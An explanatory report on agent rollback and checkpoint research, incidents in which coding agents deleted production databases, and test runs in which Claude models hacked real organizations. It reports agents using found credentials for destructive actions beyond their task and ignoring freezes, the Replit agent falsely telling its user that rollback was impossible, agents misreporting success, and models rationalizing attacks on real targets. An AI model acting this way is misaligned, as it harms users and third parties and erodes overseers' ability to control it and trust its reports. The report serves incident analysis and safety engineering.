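*Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) proposes training agents to predict whether an action is reversible and to think longer before taking one that isn't. Training would penalize a wrong action more heavily if it was also irreversible. The paper is a technical disclosure and includes no test results.

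*PERMANENCE*, a training environment for language models, reports results for a similar idea. The model has to predict how recoverable an action is before taking it, in simulations of a file system, a database and the version-control system Git. The right answer depends on the state of the simulated system as well as on the command. Deleting a folder is less serious if there is a backup, but permanent if there is no backup, the trash is off and Git isn't tracking the files. After 1,200 training episodes, the model classified all 24 valid test scenarios correctly. With so few scenarios, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%, and the simulations leave out much of what can go wrong with a real backup. But they do require the model to check for a backup before it decides, because the name of the command isn't enough to tell whether a deletion can be undone.

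## Saving and restoring the state of software agents

Engineers can save an agent's state before an action and restore it if something goes wrong, instead of predicting whether the action can be undone. Unlike a chess program's state, which is just a position, a software agent's state is spread over several places. Checkpoints often cover only some of them, as Claude Code's do.

### What a checkpoint has to include

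*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how rollbacks fail when they restore only part of an agent's state. The table lists the main parts, each with an example of what can go wrong if a rollback leaves it out.

| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent still reads about changes that no longer exist |
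| Files | The agent assumes that a file is intact although it has overwritten it |
| Running processes | A server keeps running with settings from the abandoned attempt |
| Databases | The agent adds the same record a second time |
| Long-term memory | A false conclusion from the abandoned attempt turns up in a later task |
| Cached model state | The model keeps using text that is no longer in the conversation |

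The simplest rollback deletes the latest messages from the conversation, but it doesn't undo changes on the disk. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system called Crab, which saves the agent's sandbox after turns that change files or processes. Crab can skip most turns because they change nothing that would need restoring. It restored the agent's local state in cases where rewinding the conversation did not.

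### Deleted text in the model's cache

When a language model reads a conversation, it computes a set of numbers for each word or part of a word. Serving software often stores these numbers in a key-value cache so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for its next reply. If an application deletes messages but keeps using the old cache, the model still works from the deleted text.

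Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, measured the effect of such a leftover cache. Seven open models had to send a document to an approved recipient after the application had abandoned a branch of the conversation that named a different recipient. Zhang and Yang gave each model the same new text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining messages. The models sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Four of the models made the mistake at least once. With the old cache, the models chose the same recipients as when the abandoned text was still in the conversation.

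The fault can occur only if an application keeps a session's cache after deleting messages. Some servers, such as vLLM, look up cached results by the exact text of the request, so they don't reuse results cached for the deleted messages. Zhang and Yang also wrote the misleading text themselves, so their test shows that the fault is possible but not how common it is.

Shah and Kathrotia propose giving an identifier to each saved version of the files, conversation, memory and cache, and recording which versions belong together. After a rollback, a program can check that the restored versions match. They tested their full set of records, which also covers other kinds of fault, on 240 constructed runs, half with a planted fault. The records revealed 98.3% of the faults, while a log of the agent's tool calls revealed 16.7%. The test favors the records because the planted faults were of the kinds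 they are meant to catch.

### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's conversation and files to the same earlier moment. Before each output from the language model, the system saves the conversation so far and the contents of the agent's working folder. It keeps the saved files in a private Git repository outside that folder.

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back. One tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent did after each, and another restores the one it picks. Before going back, the agent has to write a note about what it learned from the abandoned attempt, such as which explanation proved wrong and what to try instead. AgentRewind then removes files created since the checkpoint, restores changed and deleted ones, and cuts the conversation back to the same point. It adds the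 new note and any notes from earlier rewinds, and the agent continues. AgentRewind reads the results of earlier steps from its log instead of running those steps again, so a request sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice.

Restoring a saved state does not undo network requests or revert external services and programs running outside the working folder. It also does not revert files that hold passwords or, if the working folder is itself a Git repository, its commit history.

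To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments based on tasks from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements, and the agent doesn't see the full list. When it submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. A run ends when the agent has met every requirement or has failed the same one five times in a row.

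Some ordinary steps in these assignments destroy information. In one assignment, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and also recover colleagues' lost work from it. If it removes the passwords first, it can no longer recover the work. The agent can still solve every assignment without going back if it does the steps in the right order.

The table shows the share of assignments that two OpenAI models completed, averaged over three runs.

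| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent continues, and a small safety model reviews every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent starts over with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent can go back with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Starting over achieved more than half of AgentRewind's improvement for GPT-5.4. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much the choice of checkpoint adds, because AgentRewind's agent wrote its own notes, while a program wrote the record for the agent that started over. For GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over starting over was not statistically significant. The safety model nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, presumably because it blocked many actions the agent needed.

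One task shows how going back only part of the way can help. The agent had to repair a program library for astronomical images and then catalog a set of images, without changing six deliberately damaged test files. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. When it continued from there, it could not recreate the originals and met only 9 of the 10 requirements. When it started over, it got the files back but lost the repairs, and 26 new attempts all failed. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the cataloging, kept the repairs, used the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

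MettleBench suits this method because its assignments contain many destructive steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that other researchers designed, GPT-5.4 completed 74 tasks with AgentRewind, 70 by continuing and 63 by starting over. In all these tests, a program reliably alerted the agent when its work was wrong, and the agent had no limit on time or computation. Without such a program, an agent might not notice that it should go back.

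### Restoring only half the state

Zhuang and colleagues also tested AgentRewind using GPT-5.4 with parts of the system switched off one at a time. When the system restored the conversation but not the files, the agent completed only 43.9% of the assignments, compared with 62.2% when it never went back. The files still contained the agent's changes, but its conversation no longer showed them, apart from whatever it had put in its note.

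Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 65.9%, hardly better than continuing. The agent could still read about everything it had done, including work that the rollback had removed.

The note also mattered. When AgentRewind restored both parts but left out the note, the agent completed 51.2%, probably because it had no record of why its attempt had failed and so repeated the mistake.

### Keeping lessons and dropping outdated facts

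A note can also mislead the agent. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, takes it, later gets stuck, and goes back to a moment before it opened the drawer. A note that the drawer contains a key would still be true, but a note that the agent has the key would now be false.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory that keeps such statements apart. It contains the goal, reusable knowledge about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, such as where it is and what it is carrying, because the restored conversation already supplies that. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback undid, the agent is supposed to recheck the observation before relying on it.

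Their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, also doesn't leave the decision to the agent alone. The agent can ask to go back, but a separate call to the same language model, the reviewer, decides whether it should. The reviewer also checks the run on a schedule. After each check that lets the agent continue, it rates the urgency of the next one as a number ρ between 0 and 1, and the next check follows after

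4 + 4 · (1 − ρ)

steps, which is 4 steps if the run looks bad and 8 if it looks fine. If the reviewer decides to go back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint at which the problem did not yet exist, so that the agent keeps as much correct work as possible.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld; ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments; and GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. With Qwen3.8-27B, it raised the success rate on ScienceWorld from 70.1% to 79.7% and on ALFWorld from 96.3% to 99.3%. On GAIA it reached 50.7%, compared with 49.3% for the plain agent and 52.6% for Reflexion, an older method that gives the agent feedback on its mistakes but doesn't restore anything.

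On ScienceWorld, another model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 67.9% of the tasks without any recovery, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with lessons alone and 76.8% with both. These figures support combining the two, as AgentRewind does. They don't isolate the benefit of filtering out outdated facts, since the version with rollback alone had no lessons to filter. Timing mattered just as much, since the complete system solved only 69.0% when the scheduled checks came at fixed intervals. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for AgentRewind, and solved 53.5%, fewer than the agent without any recovery.

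### When the restored agent would repeat the error

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how much recovery could matter in long runs. At each step, the agent has a 3% chance of making a lingering error, which then has a 5% chance of ruining the run at each later step. Without recovery, the run gets through 100 steps about 11% of the time. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of removing a lingering error, this rises to about 64%. The numbers are made up, but the model shows that a moderate ability to recover can outweigh frequent mistakes.

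Restoring the agent's state doesn't always remove the error. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyze 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. According to its analysis, returning the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A note about the failed attempt might have rescued some of these runs.

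The first error came at a median of 18% of the way through the run, but the failure became visible much later. A system that kept only its most recent checkpoints would often have discarded the one it needed. No human checked the model's judgments about restoring, so the counts are rough. The runs also had no lasting effects on outside systems, so they don't test cases where restoring the agent's own state is not enough.

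### Paying twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such effects can cause. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference number, makes the transfer and then crashes during a later step. The software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored conversation shows no payment, so the agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

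Services use reference numbers to recognize repeated requests. This works well for ordinary programs, which can send exactly the same request again. A language model writes the request anew, and the new version can differ from the first even with settings meant to make the output repeatable.

Zheng and colleagues restored an agent ten times to a checkpoint just before an action such as a payment to a simulated bank, and the action happened twice every time. In ten runs without a restore, it never happened twice. The experiment used one agent with one model and put the checkpoint where a duplicate was most likely, so ordinary use should produce duplicates less often.

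After the rollback, the agent no longer has the key from the drawer, but Bob still has the money. A memory that treats everything after the checkpoint as undone would therefore lead the agent to pay him again. AgentRewind's note could prevent this if the agent mentions the payment in it, but an agent that crashes has no chance to write one.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 major agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents. None guaranteed that an action happens exactly once. Users had reported duplicate emails in CrewAI, duplicate charges in n8n, and tools that ran again when an agent resumed in LangGraph. In the code editor Cursor, undoing one agent's work could also revert the work of others. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding does not undo external effects. The survey collected reports of faults, so it doesn't show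 how often they occur.

### Reusing the same reference number

The most direct remedy is to choose the reference number before the first attempt and store it where a rollback can't erase it. If the service carries out a request with a given number only once and returns the original result for any repeat, the agent can retry safely. Engineers call such a number an idempotency key.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested these keys in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, in which requests could time out, arrive late or arrive twice. When only some of the services accepted keys, agents duplicated an action in 28% of runs. When every service accepted them for every request that changed something, the rate fell to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry. The payment to Bob also went wrong because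 the number changed. When software attached the keys automatically, agents completed 99% of runs with every action done exactly once.

If a service doesn't accept keys, an agent can check whether its first attempt worked before trying again. The strongest models did this, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. But when the first request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs.

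Li proved that checking can't solve this problem if the delay has no known limit. Suppose an agent sees no payment, waits ten minutes, still sees none and pays again. This is the right decision if the first request was lost, but it results in two payments if the first request arrives after fifteen minutes. The agent sees the same thing in both cases before it decides. In one of Li's tests, delays were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 40 seconds and two hours, so about 13% of delayed requests would still be on their way after an hour.

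Li tested agents whose requests had failed but did not test agents restored from checkpoints, which are in a worse position. The agents in Li's tests usually saw an error message, which gave them a reason to check. An agent restored to a moment before its payment has no sign that it tried to pay.

### Recording effects or holding them back

The software around the agent can also log irreversible actions where a rollback won't change the record. Zheng and colleagues propose that after a rollback, a language model should compare each new action with this log. If the new action has the same purpose as a logged one, the system returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If the purpose differs, for example because a payment would go to someone else, the system blocks the action until there is an explicit decision to start a new branch.

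This assumes that the log is complete and that the model judges purposes correctly. If the user really wants to send Bob another $500, the request looks just like an accidental repeat. A crash between the payment and the log entry would also leave the log incomplete. Wang and colleagues' review lists the system as a prototype, but Zheng and colleagues write that they have not yet implemented it, so their experiments demonstrate the fault but don't test the remedy.

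Delayed release keeps effects inside the system until the agent has finished a larger part of its work. Cordon, a system covered in both reviews, puts outgoing effects in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. Until then, a rollback can delete them. According to Shah and Kathrotia, this reduced irreversible mistakes in tests. Delayed release works only for effects that can wait. An email usually can, but a flight may sell out in the meantime, and the agent may need the booking number for its next step. The checks also have to detect bad combinations of effects.

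An outbox is also useful when software forks an agent, which means starting several copies from one checkpoint to try different continuations. Zhuang and colleagues mention DeltaBox, a sandbox that saves and restores both files and running processes in milliseconds, which would make forking fast. But if the copies can all reach the bank, each one could make a payment. With an outbox, the software can release only the effects of the copy it keeps. Wang and colleagues describe another method, backed by computer-checked proofs, that determines whether it is safe to fork, restore or merge copies of an agent. It needs a complete record of the agent's past requests and permissions.

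### Offsetting what has already happened

After an action has affected an outside system, the agent may still be able to compensate for it with another action. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this for databases, which they called "sagas". They split a long transaction into short steps and paired each step with another that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the offsetting steps for the completed steps in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel, but can't get a concert ticket, would cancel the hotel and then the flight. Wang and colleagues' review includes Planarian, a 2026 system that does something similar for agents. It saves the local state, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs those actions during a rollback.

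Every step must have a compensating action that works. If each of the two cancellations independently succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed only 81% of the time. The hotel may also keep a fee. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer still paid twice for a while.

Most of these recovery systems are from 2026. Cordon and Planarian have experimental results, but Wang and colleagues conclude that no system in their comparison removes the need to check what outside services have already done. The agent's own report is a poor source for this, since agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

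## Coding agents that deleted databases and files

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers depended on, and the backups seemed to disappear with it. Most of the information about the incident comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, the company that hosted the database, both of whom had reasons to blame others.

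### Nine seconds

Crane describes what happened in a post on X from the following day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that holds a database's files.

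To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, identified only by its ID, and Railway's system deleted it without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production data, and Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

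Accounts differ on which token the agent used and how it got it. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. This is probably a mistake, since Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" the token (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found it on the user's machine, which matches Crane's account.

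### Were the backups gone?

Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The backups save space by storing only what has changed and sharing the rest with the volume. They are enough if an agent damages a few records, but they don't protect against losing the whole volume.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to pick up cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. A rollback can't undo a payment or an email, so those records still existed outside the database. For the same reason, the payment service Stripe was still billing companies that had signed up during those three months, even though they were missing from the restored database.

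On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch, although Crane had publicly alerted Cooper on X within 10 minutes of the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The deletion was therefore reversible, but only by Railway. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

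Eleven days earlier, another customer wrote on Railway's support forum that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same command, and asked whether any backup existed (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and the thread ends without a recovery. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, as Abdelwahab writes, there should have been one for this customer too.

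### Five failures behind one command

The agent apparently believed that its command would affect only staging. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed this and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This is plausible, but a language model writes such an explanation after the fact, and it may not describe what led to the action. If the explanation is right, the agent guessed wrong about whether the volume was shared, which it could have checked with almost no effort.

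The agent also had instructions that should have stopped it. The rule it quoted to Crane forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. A request to a hosting company isn't a Git command, so the agent would have had to follow the rule's purpose instead of its wording. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

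The token gave the agent far more power than Crane intended. Crane writes that every Railway token in effect allows any operation, and that the page for creating tokens had no warning about this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment of one project, but concedes that the process led users toward the broadest kind. A narrower token might not have helped, because domains usually belong to the live service, and a token for managing them might also have had access to the live volume. Apart from a login system for outside apps, none of the options Abdelwahab lists limits a token to one kind of operation.

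Railway's API also deleted the volume immediately, without the 48-hour delay and emailed restore link that users get when they delete a volume in the dashboard.

The last failure was that the same command removed the customer's backups from view. In the first section's example, two weak safeguards were enough together as long as they failed independently. PocketOS's delay and backups failed together because the agent's single request went through an old part of the API that bypassed both.

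### An agent that was wrong about undo

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds apps from instructions in plain language. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it wasn't supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

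The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's July 19 post that "the rollback did work", though Fortune writes that he recovered the data manually. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, later said that the agent had no access to the documentation on backups and rollback, which would mean that it was guessing when it said a rollback was impossible.

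If an agent wrongly reports that data is lost, the user may stop trying to recover it or may overwrite it while rebuilding. Lemkin told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's claim.

### A preview that emptied the database

In a case from July 2026, an agent emptied a website's live database with a command meant for looking ahead. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a Reddit post by the developer, who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures, to compare two structures. To do this, Prisma can replay old structural changes in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the scratch copy.

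Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then rebuilt the structure from an outdated list of changes that left out two tables. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and copies elsewhere, but had to rebuild and refill the site. The harm was limited because it was a personal project.

Comparing structures in a scratch copy is a sensible way to check a change before making it, but it is unsafe if the real database is mistaken for the copy. Companies made a similar mistake in security tests when they told models that a real network was simulated.

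Abdelwahab writes that agents often keep going after a mistake and can make things worse. In this case, the agent stopped, checked for damage and admitted to the developer that it had destroyed the database.

### Two disputed or thinly documented cases

In September 2026, Claude Code "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folder entries that lead to other folders elsewhere on the disk. If a program follows junctions while deleting a folder, it also deletes the files in the folders they lead to, even if the command didn't include those folders. At more than 450 files per second, a user who was watching could hardly have saved much.

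The October 2026 case may not have involved an agent. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that many hundreds of days of work were lost, and that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about an AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* states the agent's role as fact in its opening, but also reports that TV4 blamed "the human factor".

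TV4 then investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's account is the better documented of the two, although TV4 was investigating its own production. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, but the premiere has moved to 2027.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

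Incident reports can't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten such deletions would be alarming if there had been a thousand runs, but not if there had been a billion.

The reported cases aren't a fair sample of the failures. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while antjanlaban's account of the same command, apparently run by a person, got one reply. A user who restores a folder from a backup in five minutes probably never reports the failure publicly. For the same reason, these cases can't show whether agents are more careless than people.

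### Which remedies would have helped

Incident reports are more useful for testing remedies because we can ask what each remedy would have changed. The answers in the table are judgments, and those for the last two cases are especially uncertain.

| Case | Delayed deletion | Separate, recent backups | Narrower credentials | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the token could not delete volumes | Yes, if the request showed that the volume was live |
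| Replit | Rollback did the same job | Rollback did the same job | Yes, if the agent could not change live data | Yes, if software enforced it |
| Live database used as scratch copy | Only if it covered emptied tables | Yes | Yes, with read-only access | Doubtful, since the command looked harmless |
| 48,000 files | Yes, if the files went to a recycle bin | Yes | Yes, if the agent could change only its own project | Doubtful, if the request did not list linked folders |
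| Television edit (agent's role denied) | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

With delayed deletion, Railway's software sets a time for the deletion and marks the volume accordingly, as Abdelwahab describes in another post. The owner can cancel until then. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so even an hour's delay would have left enough time to cancel. Since the incident, Railway has applied the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups too. A reply in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, confirms the new grace period.

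This remedy applies only to the operation it delays. Railway delays the deletion of a volume, but an agent with database access could still empty every table without deleting the volume. Overwriting a file also destroys its contents without deleting it. The delay is also little help if the credential that starts a deletion can skip the waiting period, as Crane's token did.

Backups cover more kinds of damage, as long as they work and the agent can't reach them. Replit's *September 4, 2026* (2026), a page of release notes, describes a new option that saves a full copy of the production database each day. Restoring one can lose up to a day of data, and users who never turn the option on have no such copy. TV4's failed backup shows why somebody should try restoring from a backup before it is needed. Many of the checkpoint systems in the previous section have a similar weakness because they cover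 only part of what an agent can change.

Restricting an agent's credentials can prevent damage that would otherwise need repair. After Lemkin's posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now says that the agent can't modify the production database. A mistake can still reach production, but only when the user publishes the app. Replit then applies any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a table.

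Restricting an agent's access also limits the work it can do. Read-only access would have prevented the agent from wiping the developer's website, but also from fixing the site's content, which was part of its job. A separate test database with a fresh copy of the data would have let it do much of that work safely.

### Asking a person first

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't give itself, such as a code sent by text message. This would have been much stronger than the freeze Lemkin asked for, which was only an instruction to the agent. Crane also mentions a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a bug in the software that was supposed to enforce the restriction.

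However, people don't always heed warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's encryption, but only a third of Firefox's. They continued past a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing, and a tenth of Firefox's. How often people heed a warning therefore depends heavily on its type and design. Many encryption warnings are false alarms, so the study can't show how many of these decisions were mistakes. Its results also may not apply to a coding agent's requests for permission, which may come many times an hour, mostly for harmless steps.

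As a made-up example, suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a week, and one in 2,000 of the actions it proposes would destroy something important. The user would see a dangerous request about once every ten weeks, after approving some 2,000 harmless ones. If the agent asked only before actions it couldn't undo, say four times a week, the dangerous request would be one of about 40, and the user would have time to read each of them. But this requires recognizing such actions in advance. Antipov recommends requiring confirmation for Prisma's migration commands, which would have flagged the one that emptied the database, though a developer who is asked to approve a comparison has little reason to refuse.

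Confirmation also fails if the person shares the agent's mistake. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume meant to delete a volume, and would probably have clicked "yes" if asked. The request in Crane's case identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A useful confirmation would have to state that the volume holds the production database, and Railway's software would have to look that up, because the agent would probably have described it as a staging volume.

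## Security tests in which the simulation was real

An agent that mistakes a live database for a scratch copy, as one did in July 2026, can do real damage while only trying to look ahead. In four security tests that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the testers mistakenly told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet, and the models broke into real organizations' systems.

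All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden text, called the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

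Anthropic started looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents within a day. In August, staff found a fourth incident in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this larger review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

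| Model | Effects on outsiders | What the model took the systems to be | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | The model used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's system, downloaded data on several hundred users and deleted an account | A real company taking part in the exercise | The system stopped responding |
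| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered one security company's database | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered one company's systems and downloaded files | A replica of the internet | The model recognized a real company and stopped |

The July report called the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious of the first three, but did not mention the deleted account. The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package probably all belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. The public repository's security system removed the package in less than an hour. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) reports that an outsider independently identified the package, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part of the story.

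The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other incidents was in April, about three months before the review. When Anthropic notified the first three organizations on July 27, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Meta and Google have since confirmed similar events in tests of their own models (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

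### Planning on the assumption that nothing is real

When an agent assumes that nothing in its environment is real, it is making a prediction, and if that prediction is wrong, the error affects every later step of its plan. A web agent can correct a wrong guess about the next page by looking at the page that loads, but looking at real results doesn't correct this error, because the agent takes them for simulated ones.

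Suppose an action gains b if its target is simulated and does harm h if the target is real, and let p be the chance that the target is real. The action is worth taking only if

(1 − p)·b > p·h

which means that p must be below b/(b + h). If h is a thousand times b, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The gain in these tests was a better score, and the possible harm fell on strangers, so a ratio of a thousand doesn't seem excessive.

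Anthropic later paused a copy of the Mythos 5 run at an early point and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. The model answered 5%. With h = 1,000b, acting at 5% is worth 0.95b − 50b, a loss of about 49b. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model kept going with the task, called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2% or less. The probability would have to be below about 0.1% to justify acting. The model also argued that its next step, registering an account, did no harm in itself. That was true, but the account's only use was to publish the malicious package. Across many such conversations in which the model had admitted some chance of real harm, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

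Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but usually said it had permission to attack, so the more important question was whether the company had agreed to take part. Here p is the probability that the target is real and its owner has not agreed. When asked to estimate the probability of each possibility, the model gave an average of 25% to the target being a real company with no connection to the exercise. At 25%, an action is worth taking only if the harm is less than three times the gain.

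At the start, the agent could reasonably assume it was in a simulation. As a made-up example, suppose one test run in 10,000 is connected to the internet by accident. Then p begins at 0.01%, well below the limit. If the agent then sees something that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, p rises to about 1%, ten times the limit. An agent has to keep updating p during the run, because a few strong pieces of evidence are enough to rule out actions that were acceptable an hour earlier.

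An agent can also check whether its environment is real, as the research model did. After losing contact with its target, that model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this stretch of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. A check that misses three quarters of real environments is of little use. If the probability that the environment is real is 1% beforehand, a result pointing to a simulation lowers it only to about 0.75%, even if the check never mistakes a simulation for a real environment. To bring the probability below 0.1%, the check would have to miss fewer than one real environment in ten.

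### The case against the testers

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. The prompts described an environment without internet access, and none specified which systems were off limits. Security exercises often include realistic companies, so a convincing website did not prove that the target was real. In the Opus 4.7 test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

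Three of the tests had also reached something like a dead end. Opus 4.7 had attacked its intended target at length without finding the flag. The research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried eight times to end the task with a command that didn't work. The lack of an exit mattered, because when Anthropic replayed the research model's run and gave it a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

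The operational explanation doesn't fit every case. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately provided internet access, and Mythos 5 still went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### The case against the models

By September, Anthropic saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness.

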